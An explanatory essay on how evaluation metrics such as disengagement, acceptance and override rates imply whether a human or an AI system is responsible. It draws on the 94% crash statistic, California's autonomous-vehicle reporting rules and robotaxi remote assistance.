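# How Evaluation Metrics Imply Who Is Responsible: The Human or the AI System

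## What does it mean for a metric to imply who is responsible?

When a person and an AI system share a task, the organisation in charge usually summarises the work as a rate. Companies testing automated cars report disengagements per mile, which occur when the vehicle leaves automated mode and a person takes over driving. Software firms track the acceptance rate, the share of AI suggestions shown to a programmer that the programmer accepts, and the edit rate, the share of AI-produced work that a person later changes. Some insurers and hospitals track an override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a person reverses. Whoever defines one of these rates must first decide whose action is normal and whose is a departure worth counting. Because the rates look like neutral counts, a reader can easily mistake that decision for a finding about who did the work.

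The same events can be summarized by different metrics. Suppose an AI coding agent drafts 1,000 changes to a company's software. A human reviewer approves 970 and rejects 30, and over the following month programmers edit 290 of the approved changes, leaving 680 as the agent wrote them. A manager could truthfully report that "humans approved 97%", that "AI completed 68% without human changes" (680 of 1,000), or that "humans had to correct 30% of what was approved" (290 of 970).

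In "humans approved 97%", the person is the subject and makes the decisions. The AI supplies proposals, and the 30 that failed are the exceptions. In "AI completed 68% without human changes", the AI is the subject and finishes the work, while the person appears only after "without", which treats human involvement as an interruption that did not occur. The human is the subject again in the sentence about correction, but that sentence treats approved AI code as normal and human work as the exception, and the words "had to" imply that the AI made that work necessary.

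All three sentences are accurate, but we can't tell from the log which is fairest, because it doesn't record why people made edits or how carefully they reviewed drafts. A programmer may have fixed the agent's bug, renamed a variable, or responded to a customer's change of mind. The log would show the same 970 approvals whether the reviewer read each draft for twenty minutes or quickly approved them all.

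### Five choices inside a rate

Whoever builds a rate like this makes at least five choices, and any of them can shift credit or blame between the human and the AI system.

One is which events are counted. If only a rejection counts as human intervention, people intervened in 3% of the log's changes; if a later edit counts too, the figure is 32%. Crash statistics have the same problem. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of crashes that companies had reported for highly automated vehicles for *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They judged that only 22% were, or might be, incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting every crash the companies reported therefore gives a total more than four times as high as counting only those incidents.

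The choice of denominator matters as much. It makes little difference in the log, where 290 edits are 30% of approved changes and 29% of all drafts. But if a stricter reviewer had rejected 600 of the 1,000 drafts and programmers had still edited 290 of the remaining 400, the edit rate would be 73% of approved changes and still 29% of all drafts. Neither denominator includes code that people wrote without the agent.

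A metric also has a default actor, the party whose action it treats as the normal course, so that it counts only the other party's departures from that course. One way to identify the default actor is to ask who gets the credit when nothing happens. A mile without a disengagement counts as a mile the system drove, even if a safety driver (the person in a test vehicle who must watch the system and take over when needed) was alert throughout. When a programmer ignores a code suggestion, the programmer just keeps typing, so the default actor is the programmer. The default can change with the rate being reported. At an acceptance rate of 30%, an accepted suggestion looks like the event, but at 97%, readers probably notice the refusals instead.

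The attribution window is the period before an event during which a system must have been active for the event to be attributed to it. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, analysed crashes in which the automated driving system had been engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. A crash 31 seconds after the system switched off would fall outside that window. For code, the window would set how recently the AI must have written a line for a person's edit to count as a correction of the AI.

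Finally, people and companies record events differently. About half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, partly because drivers fear higher insurance premiums, whereas self-driving companies had to log even minor incidents until a 2025 rule change. Comparing the two raw counts would therefore have measured differences in reporting as well as driving.

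In their usual forms, the four rates come out as follows.

| Rate | Event counted | Denominator | Default actor | Attribution window | Who records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | A person takes over driving | Miles in automated mode | The system | The moment of takeover | The testing company, which in California reports to the state |
| Acceptance | A person takes a suggestion | Suggestions shown | The person | The moment of acceptance; later deletion falls outside | The coding tool |
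| Edit | A person changes AI output | AI output delivered or approved | The system | From delivery to a cut-off the analyst picks | The employer's or vendor's software |
| Override | A person reverses a recommendation | Recommendations issued | The system | From recommendation to final decision | The organisation using the system |

### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and some of the trouble with these rates comes from switching between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Suppose one of the 680 unedited changes in the log takes down the company's payment page.

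Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outage. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The agent's draft and the reviewer's approval both pass, since the faulty code would not have gone live if either had been missing. Under this test, a party either is a cause or is not, and there is no need to identify the main cause. A percentage instead encourages readers to think about how much each party contributed.

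Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The agent's task was to draft and the reviewer's was to check. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. They also say that whoever assigns a role should make it clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the actor's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic assignment is expecting a person to take over an automated vehicle instantaneously. Expecting a reviewer to check 1,000 drafts in one afternoon might be unrealistic too.

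Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two parts, being the author of an outcome and being open to blame for it. Legal liability means being subject to a legal sanction, which may include an order to pay compensation. They hold that companies can bear both but AI systems can bear neither, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and because, in their view, such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. On this assumption, moral blame and legal liability must still fall on a person or an institution, whatever share of the work is attributed to the AI in a rate.

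In practice, a party can be responsible in one sense but not another. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that a person can have a major role in an automated process and still contribute little to its outcome, for instance when everything the person knows about a situation comes from the system. Their formula for the human share is one of several attempts to separate the human's contribution from the system's. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on their work, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as an employer may be for an employee's mistake.

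So a metric may credit one party while another answers for the failures. "AI completed 68% without human changes" is good publicity for the firm that sells the agent. But when the payment page goes down, the reviewer's name is on the approval, and customers will take their claims to the company that ran the page. The term "driverless car" similarly leaves out the companies behind the car. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Congress that there are no driverless cars, since "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers", as ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* reported.

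### The 94% figure

One US statistic about human drivers began as a count and came to be used publicly as a judgment of who was responsible. For NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers monitored police and ambulance radio between July 2005 and December 2007 so that they could reach crashes before the police had cleared the scene. They investigated only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that had drawn an ambulance crew and in which at least one light passenger vehicle needed towing, among other conditions. They treated each crash as a "simplified linear chain of events" and recorded at least 600 variables. One of these was the "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and often the last failure in the chain. Researchers normally assigned one critical reason to each crash.

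The famous 94% figure comes from an NHTSA memo, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which used a weighted sample of 5,470 of these crashes to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. Researchers had assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of them, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown. NHTSA warned in the memo that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. It added that the researchers had inspected vehicles only from the outside, so the figures might not reflect the role of internal faults.

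In one crash from the 2008 survey, a 1997 Isuzu pickup was overtaking a minivan in the rain on a curving highway, where four lanes narrowed to three and a downhill grade turned into a steep climb. Its rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The driver felt the back of the truck slip, lost control, hit a concrete wall and bounced into the minivan. NHTSA chose this crash to illustrate vehicle deficiency, yet the critical reason was coded as a driver decision error, driving too fast for the conditions. The bald tyres and the wet road were coded as associated factors.

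When a human is driving, the driver controls the steering and braking, so the last link in the chain will nearly always be something the driver did or failed to do. The coding rule therefore probably accounts for a good part of the 94%, but not all of it. Before the memo appeared, Smith, in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, had compiled older studies that used different methods and reached similar totals. One of them, a 1979 investigation, found human error to be a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93% of the crashes it examined. Drivers do make mistakes in most crashes, but the critical reason cannot establish that the mistake was the only thing to fix, or that removing the driver would prevent the crash. Smith also reported that several NHTSA officials had said they deliberately avoided the language of causation.

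Officials later dropped that restraint. In NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), a speech to an automated-vehicle conference, the agency's administrator said that 94% of crashes "can be tied back to a human choice or error". The administrator then imagined preventing or mitigating "19 of every 20 crashes" and called this the promise of automated vehicles. Two years later, according to the transcript of Chao (2018), in *AV 3.0 Summit Event*, Secretary of Transportation Elaine Chao called human error the "root cause" of highway deaths and injuries and "a factor in 94% of all highway accidents". She was presenting the critical reason as a root cause, and applying to all accidents a figure from a sample of daytime and evening crashes serious enough for an ambulance and a tow truck.

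State agencies repeated the 94% figure too. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) listed half a dozen public bodies and associations that had used it, including an Ohio agency that argued for automated vehicles because they would eliminate human error altogether. People also used the figure in arguments unrelated to automation. A witness gave Maine's legislature a copy of NHTSA's memo with a note saying that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, as a reason to support a bill on vehicle safety inspections. The pages before the note include the memo's own caution about the outside-only inspections behind its vehicle figures.

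IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) sorts the driver errors in the same survey by type. Failures of perception alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitated drivers for another 10%, so a car that eliminated only these two problems would avoid about a third of crashes. The rest could still happen unless designers built the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. An industry consortium replied that its members were already doing this and put the avoidable share at about 72%, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). Both sides were by then arguing about what an automated car would do in the driver's place, which the safety case depends on but the 94% figure does not measure.

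Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which independently investigates transport accidents, objected on other grounds. In January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that the statistic was misleading and that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility they have for improving safety", including the Department of Transportation. Homendy did not claim that drivers bear no responsibility. *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, the report as carried by Transport Topics, adds that NHTSA promised to revise its wording. Within days the agency had removed the figure from its materials, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), an interview in which Homendy listed the people whose responsibility the figure had obscured: planners, designers, engineers and regulators.

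People kept using the 94% figure after its removal. In February 2026, a press release from the Office of Congressman Bob Latta, *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), cited NHTSA in attributing 94% of some six million annual accidents to human error. The release promoted the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to set national rules for automated vehicles. By July, supporters of automation had less need for the figure. Teoh and colleagues compared crash rates directly and found that Waymo's driverless cars had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The result covers only the vehicles they studied, but it is based on what those vehicles did rather than inferred from human drivers' mistakes.

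### Are these only counts?

Many engineers would say that nobody designed these metrics to apportion responsibility, and that a reader who treats one as a verdict is mistaken. A disengagement log helps a team find faults in its software, and an acceptance rate tells a product manager whether programmers find the suggestions useful. The history of the 94% gives this view some support, since NHTSA said plainly what the critical reason did not mean. Espeland likewise put a notice on the crash presentation that "no safety claims are being made". The survey can also be used fairly, as Fulton (2026) did in *Written Testimony of Finch Fulton*. Fulton, who had worked on automated-vehicle policy under Chao, told a House subcommittee that human error is the "final critical factor" in over 90% of crashes. He said outright that it is not the only reason for them, and argued that preventing that final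 error is still worthwhile. A count can also suit one purpose and not another, and engineers would be worse off without it.

NHTSA did not follow its own disclaimer. Its website later said that 94% of serious crashes are "due to human error", as Streetsblog found. Patrick McKenna, then president of the association of state highway officials, told the same outlet that the intent in citing the figure was "not to assign fault", though he had testified to the Senate that over 90% of fatal crashes are a result of human error. The intended meaning of a count is weak evidence of how its users will interpret it.

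This does not show that the framing changed anything. Most officials who quoted the 94% already wanted to promote automated vehicles, and the older studies would have given them a number nearly as high. The statistic may have persuaded legislators, or it may only have been added to speeches they would have heard anyway. Whether a framing has effects is an empirical question. For the 1,000-change log, researchers could test this by showing different people the same log under different headings and seeing whether some headings lead people to check the next change less carefully, blame a different party for the outage, or give the agent more of the work.

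## What does a disengagement rate say about who is driving?

California has probably the best-known count of people intervening in an AI system's operation. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report each year how often those cars left automated mode. The California State Assembly's legislative briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the definition that applied until April 2026. A disengagement occurred when automated mode was deactivated either because the technology had failed or because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take over immediately. For driverless cars, the second condition was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the system off.

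The reports covered only cars that had testing permits and were at Level 3 or above on a six-level automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 1 and 2, the software helps with steering or speed while a person drives and watches the road. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. Level 3 requires a person ready to take over on request, Level 4 requires no person within set conditions, and Level 5 requires no person in any conditions.

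The cut-off leaves out a lot of human intervention. Someone using a Level 2 system in their own car might grab the wheel ten times on the way to work without generating a disengagement report. Companies also did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulations or in commercial service, which needs a deployment permit instead of a testing permit. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly briefing. The latest annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), covers all companies' testing from December 2024 to November 2025. About 4.2 million of those 9 million miles had no test driver in the car, so a single statewide rate would combine two quite different kinds of testing.

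### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a test car is approaching a crossing at 25 mph when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

The safety driver has a second or two to predict what the pedestrian and the car will do. Waiting to see whether the car brakes is risky, because by the time it has clearly failed to brake, there may be no room left to stop. The company has already influenced this judgement by choosing which drivers to hire and telling them how early to step in.

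When the driver brakes, automated mode ends and the car's computer stores the time and the sensor data. Nobody can then observe what the car would have done, because the driver has changed the outcome.

Engineers can estimate what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. They replay the recorded scene in simulation with the software still in control and see whether the simulated car stops in time. They also have to make assumptions about how the pedestrian would have moved, since the real pedestrian may have jumped back because the car slowed down.

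Then someone at the company decides whether to report the event. Under the old definition, the company judged whether safe operation had *required* the takeover. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* noted critics' complaint that this wording left companies "wiggle room". In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, imagines a company that reports a takeover only if its simulation shows the car hitting something. That rule would leave out an event in which the simulated car misses a pedestrian by 10 or 20 feet, which seems fair, but it would also leave out a miss of one inch.

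Outsiders have little in the filed reports to check these decisions against. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers started an average of 86% of the disengagements, sometimes out of what Khan and colleagues call "an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of what happened. The researchers say the detail varied widely because the DMV had not given companies a set of causes to choose from.

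They also summarise an earlier analysis, by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, of 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. About 147,000 came from two companies that described every human-initiated disengagement as "operator takeover", so the researchers had to set them aside. A statewide rate for those years would mostly reflect those two companies' cars and reporting habits.

A simplified formula separates the things that can move the number:

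reported rate = r × (c × f + u)

Here f is the number of situations per mile in which the driver needs to take over from the software, c is the share of these that the safety driver catches, u is the number of unneeded takeovers per mile, and r is the share of all takeovers that the company reports. A falling rate can indicate better software only if f has fallen, and f also falls when the company moves its cars to easier roads. The rate also falls if drivers miss more faults or wait longer before stepping in, or if the company reports a smaller share of takeovers.

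### Who drives an uneventful mile?

A disengagement rate treats driving by the system as the default, and California's legal definitions do the same. Under the old *Section 227.02* of the California Code of Regulations, a car was in autonomous mode when its technology performed the driving task "with or without a natural person actively supervising". The 2026 replacement, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines the "driver" as the person in control when the car is *not* in autonomous mode. So while the system is on, a test car has no driver in the legal sense, even with a trained employee in the driver's seat.

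Under the same rules, the test driver must monitor the road, supervise both the car and its software, and be able to take over immediately. The rules also list monitoring the driving environment as one of the subtasks of driving. On a supervised test mile, the test driver and the system therefore both do that subtask, but the mile is recorded as driven by the system.

The DMV states that a monitoring person does not change a test vehicle's status. If a person's presence made the car legally human-driven, a company could escape the testing rules by putting someone in the seat. This definition works for deciding which cars need a permit, but it causes problems when people treat the same miles as evidence of how well the software drives by itself. A thousand miles without a disengagement could mean that the software made no serious mistakes, or that it made some and the driver was too slow to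 catch them but got lucky.

### The incentive to hold back

Koopman's main objection is that the metric can make testing less safe. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than a rival that tells them to wait longer. If investors are watching the number, managers will feel pressure to have drivers hold off in borderline situations. Koopman imagines a test car about to run a red light late at night with nobody around. The driver knows the company wants good figures and doesn't intervene, so the car breaks the law and the disengagement rate improves. Koopman stresses that this example is made up and does not accuse companies of doing it deliberately.

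The choice of road has a similar effect. A company could collect miles by circling an empty block at 4 a.m. in good weather, or it could send its cars over Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard and learn far more, but with a much higher disengagement rate. The rate might even rise while a company is making good progress, for instance in the week it first lets its cars drive in the rain.

Executives also complained about the metric. Kyle Vogt, co-founder and then chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that its safety drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or because they reacted nervously to something the car could have handled. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Vogt comparing the nervous reaction to sitting in the back of someone else's car and feeling "the urge to grab the wheel". He also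 accused companies of choosing demonstration routes that avoid cyclists, pedestrians and difficult manoeuvres. Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora, was more measured in *Defining Progress in 2020* (2020), observing that the industry and the media had traditionally measured progress by road miles and disengagement rates, and asking what the right measure was. The law firm Fenwick, in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), added that the metric favours road testing over virtual testing, which the firm considered more insightful.

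These companies had an interest in discrediting a number that could embarrass them, yet they also used it themselves. In early 2021 Cruise announced in a blog post that it had averaged "only one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles" in 2020, and more than 60,000 miles in the second half of the year. The Robot Report (2021) quoted the post and pointed out that Cruise was among the companies calling the reports misleading. But Koopman, who had no robotaxi fleet to protect, reached much the same conclusion and wanted California to stop requiring the reports.

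The case for the metric is that the public had little else. The Robot Report called the disengagement reports "the best information available" in the absence of a standard way to evaluate a self-driving car, and even Koopman conceded that they were really the only measure of progress outsiders had. Filing was compulsory, and the DMV suspended one company's licence in February 2021 for failing to submit a report. The reports came out every year, so a reader could follow one company over time. If its roads, drivers and reporting rules stayed roughly the same, a large and steady fall in its rate would be decent evidence of better software. The reports also had some engineering value. Khan and colleagues found that, among disengagements with a known cause, the most common type of problem, at about 24%, was failing to predict what would happen next, typically what other road users would do.

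Comparing companies is much harder to justify. The DMV described the reports in its February 2026 release as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Published studies of the California data have found rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile. Differences in software, roads, drivers and reporting could all have contributed to this 15,000-fold range.

### When the takeover turns out to be unnecessary

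Companies keep their driving software secret, so outsiders usually can't check why a safety driver stepped in. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) could check because they were testing a modified version of Autoware, whose code is public. Over four days in September 2025, the Technical University of Munich team ran a Volkswagen van 26 times along a suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. A safety driver was on board for every ride, and a remote operator could also step in.

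The van covered 236 km with 30 disengagements, about one every 8 km. The team counted every unplanned takeover that changed the van's path or speed, including those that only freed it when it was stuck. This definition is broader than California's, so comparing the team's rate with Cruise's 28,520 miles per disengagement would exaggerate the difference, though it is certainly large.

Afterwards, an annotator reviewed the recordings and labeled each event with a main cause and one of five grades, from "critical safety failure" to "false positive intervention".

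| Main cause | Disengagements | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | The system lost track of a bus directly ahead |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | The van got stuck behind parked vehicles |
| Human | 6 | 20% | The driver took over although the van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | The software lost its connection to the vehicle while steering |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | The van's estimate of its own position drifted by about 2 metres |

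Seegert and colleagues conclude that the software would probably have handled the situation in all six takeovers with causes labelled "Human". They attribute these takeovers to the safety driver's lack of trust in the system.

It isn't obvious that the driver did anything wrong. Five of the six takeovers happened as the van approached an object that its sensors had detected. In eight other disengagements, the system had been tracking an object and lost it while it was still there. When it lost the bus, it planned to accelerate into the space the bus was occupying. A driver can't easily tell a detected bus from a lost one until the van does something, which may leave little time to react. Eight of these 13 takeovers involved a software fault. Given those odds and the risk of a collision, a careful driver should take over early and accept some false alarms.

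The researchers partly agree, since they also blame the van for giving the driver too little indication of how confident the system was. On that view, whoever designed the display is responsible for the failure. The researchers add, correctly, that fewer unnecessary takeovers would lower the total number of disengagements. A company can lower that number by showing drivers what the car has detected or by telling them to wait longer before taking over, but telling them to wait brings back the danger that Koopman described.

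The label also depends on what the van would have done if the driver had not taken over. The annotator judged this from recordings, without the driver's account of what they had seen or feared. The researchers acknowledge that the grading is subjective and suggest debriefing drivers in future. Six events on one route are too few to show how common unnecessary takeovers are elsewhere, but they show that "Human" can correctly identify who started a takeover without being evidence of a human mistake. The driver fulfilled their role responsibility by taking over, and this raised the disengagement rate.

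### What California counts now

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV's draft of April 2025 had kept them, but companies objected that many disengagements are discretionary or routine and reveal little about safety. The DMV accepted this in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) and said it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance. It also described the old rule as covering *any* deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", although the old definition covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. If the regulator and the companies read the rule differently, that is one more reason to doubt that the old numbers were comparable.

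Four new counts replace the old one. The table combines the testing rules with the rules for commercial service in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Count | What companies report | In testing | In commercial service | Needs a human takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | Cars with a test driver | Level 3 | Yes |
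| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Driverless cars | Levels 4 and 5 | Not for the stop, but a person has to end it |
| Hard braking | The system brakes beyond set thresholds | All test cars | No regular reports | No |
| Miles travelled | Miles in autonomous mode | All test cars | All permit holders | No |

Companies report monthly on testing and quarterly on commercial service. The testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. The DMV gives no calendar date, but if the rules took effect on the day of adoption, the date was 26 August 2026. On the same assumption, the first full quarter for commercial service was July to September, with reports due on 30 September. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*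 (2026) confirms only that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow over the coming months.

System failures are the closest successor to disengagements. A report still starts with a person taking over, but now only if that person was responding to a malfunction. Companies must report these failures whatever their simulations predict, which closes the one-inch loophole in Koopman's example. They must also describe what happened in language a non-technical reader can follow and choose from a list of causes that includes software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users, but not a driver's caution. A reported takeover is now evidence of a fault in the machine, and a takeover without such a fault is no longer recorded.

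That removes much of the old penalty for caution, but companies still have discretion over what counts as a "malfunction". Of the Autoware van's 30 disengagements, the three hardware failures and the localisation failure would clearly qualify. The six "Human" disengagements would not. On a literal reading, five in which the remote operator stepped in would not qualify either, because the rule refers to a test driver. The other 15 are debatable. When an oncoming car emerged from behind a bus, for instance, the van's perception software had worked correctly, but its planning software had no way to anticipate a vehicle that was still hidden. That could be a malfunction, or the system could have worked as built but not been built well enough. The DMV's definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which could support either reading. A company could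 therefore defend any total from 4 to 19 for the same 236 km.

An immobilisation is described as something the car does, and the person appears afterwards as the rescuer. Companies must report how long the car was stopped, what they tried first, who or what moved it in the end, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. These reports contain much more detail about the human work than a disengagement count did. But the definition depends on whether someone had to retrieve or drive the car, so a long stop may not count if the car eventually moves off. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly briefing, which also says that the cars eventually completed their trips. Many of those stops might not have qualified as immobilisations, particularly if remote assistance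 was enough to get a car moving.

Hard braking is the only new safety count that needs no human action at all. Under the final text, companies must report any braking by the automated system that meets all of these conditions:

- the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph)
- the deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second
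- the car is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more

Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 metres per second, so a reportable event must involve braking harder or longer than the minimum. According to the Assembly briefing, rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and federal regulators had investigated Cruise over cars that braked inappropriately hard. Companies must say what kind of object the system was braking for, and one of the options is "no recognized object".

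These thresholds leave companies less room for interpretation than "safe operation requires" did. But a hard stop can also be the right response to a child in the road. The DMV raised this problem when it changed the draft thresholds to avoid "over-reporting of benign safety maneuvers". The count now excludes hard stops on 25 mph streets. In test cars with a driver, the old incentive may have reversed. If the driver brakes first, the system never performs the hard stop, and the company has one fewer event to report.

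A count of miles travelled most clearly implies that the system is the default actor, because it includes no human action. The DMV now requires separate totals for cars with and without a test driver, so readers can tell supervised test miles from unsupervised ones. The supervised miles still count as the system's own, and a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 of them before it can test without anyone in the driver's seat.

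## What human help goes uncounted when the driver's seat is empty?

When a company takes the safety driver out of a car, nobody remains on board to disengage the automated driving system. People still help the car through remote assistance, giving it guidance from offices that may be in another state or country, but they normally do not steer or brake.

Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) summarises a letter to Senator Edward Markey in which Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its remote assistance. When the driving software can't confidently interpret a situation, it sends a question to an assistance centre, where a person replies, on average within seconds. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the software usually resolves the question itself. If a reply arrives, the software can use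 or reject it. Waymo therefore calls the onboard system the "primary, real-time authority" and says the company has not used remote driving to perform driving tasks.

Advice from an assistant never counted as a disengagement, because California's old definition required automated mode to end and advice leaves it on. A car could have requested help at every junction and still finished its trip with no disengagements recorded. The counts that replaced disengagements in 2026 also leave out requests for advice. The California State Assembly lists 61.5 million miles for Waymo from 2023 onwards, but no public figure shows how many of them involved an assistant's advice.

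Waymo has a better case for calling the system the driver when the driver's seat is empty than a company has on a supervised test mile. By Waymo's account, its assistants do not watch for trouble as a safety driver does, and wait for the software to contact them. The software therefore has to detect its own difficulties. If it misreads a scene with confidence, it will not request help, and even a complete log of requests would omit the mistake.

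### What seven companies would not tell a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office based its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published that March, on their answers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. Markey's staff argue that the public cannot judge claims about autonomy without that number.

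Waymo's staffing at least limits how much remote help its cars can get. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. If all 70 worked without a pause, each car would get an average of 84 seconds of human attention per hour, or 168 seconds if half the fleet was parked. So few people could not continuously drive that many cars remotely, which supports Waymo's description. But 84 seconds is enough for eight ten-second answers an hour. The true frequency could be close to that or close to zero, and a car that needs help that often is a very different product from one that almost never does.

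Publishing only the rate of help requests would repeat the problem Koopman saw with disengagements. A company whose cars requested help whenever the software was uncertain would look worse than a rival whose cars proceeded without it. Waymo also points out that the software often resolves the question itself, so a count of requests would include many that made no difference. These are good reasons to publish more than one number, such as requests alongside the replies that changed what the car did, but not to publish nothing.

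The companies did answer other questions. Half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not a US one. No other company in the group uses overseas assistants. Markey also asked about latency, the delay in sending information between the car and the assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
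| Waymo, US assistants | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, overseas assistants | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Declined to give one | Declined to give one |

Markey's staff treat the longer delays as a safety risk. For Waymo this seems to me the weaker part of their case.

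The extra 100 milliseconds of delay for its overseas staff is short compared with the seconds an assistant takes to reply, and a car travelling at 35 mph covers only about 1.6 metres in those 100 milliseconds. The research they cite found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

Delay matters more for Tesla, which told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla did not say how long the delay is or how often staff take control. Waymo has a much narrower exception, under which a US-based response team can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo says this has happened only in training.

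The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill with reporting requirements.

### A stopped school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

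There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it released this account.

A record of the event could name any of three actors.

| Actor | Event recorded | A rate it could feed | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | A wrong answer | Wrong answers per question answered | The software needed to ask, and acted on the reply |
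| The automated system | An illegal pass by a driverless car | Illegal passes per school bus encountered | A person gave the software wrong information |
| The company | An illegal pass by Waymo's service | Illegal passes per company | Whether the software or the staff need fixing |

The company is the most sensible entry for holding someone to account. Waymo built the software, designed the remote assistance service and put the assistant on duty. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would also need the other two entries, because retraining assistants and improving the car's recognition of flashing lights are different jobs.

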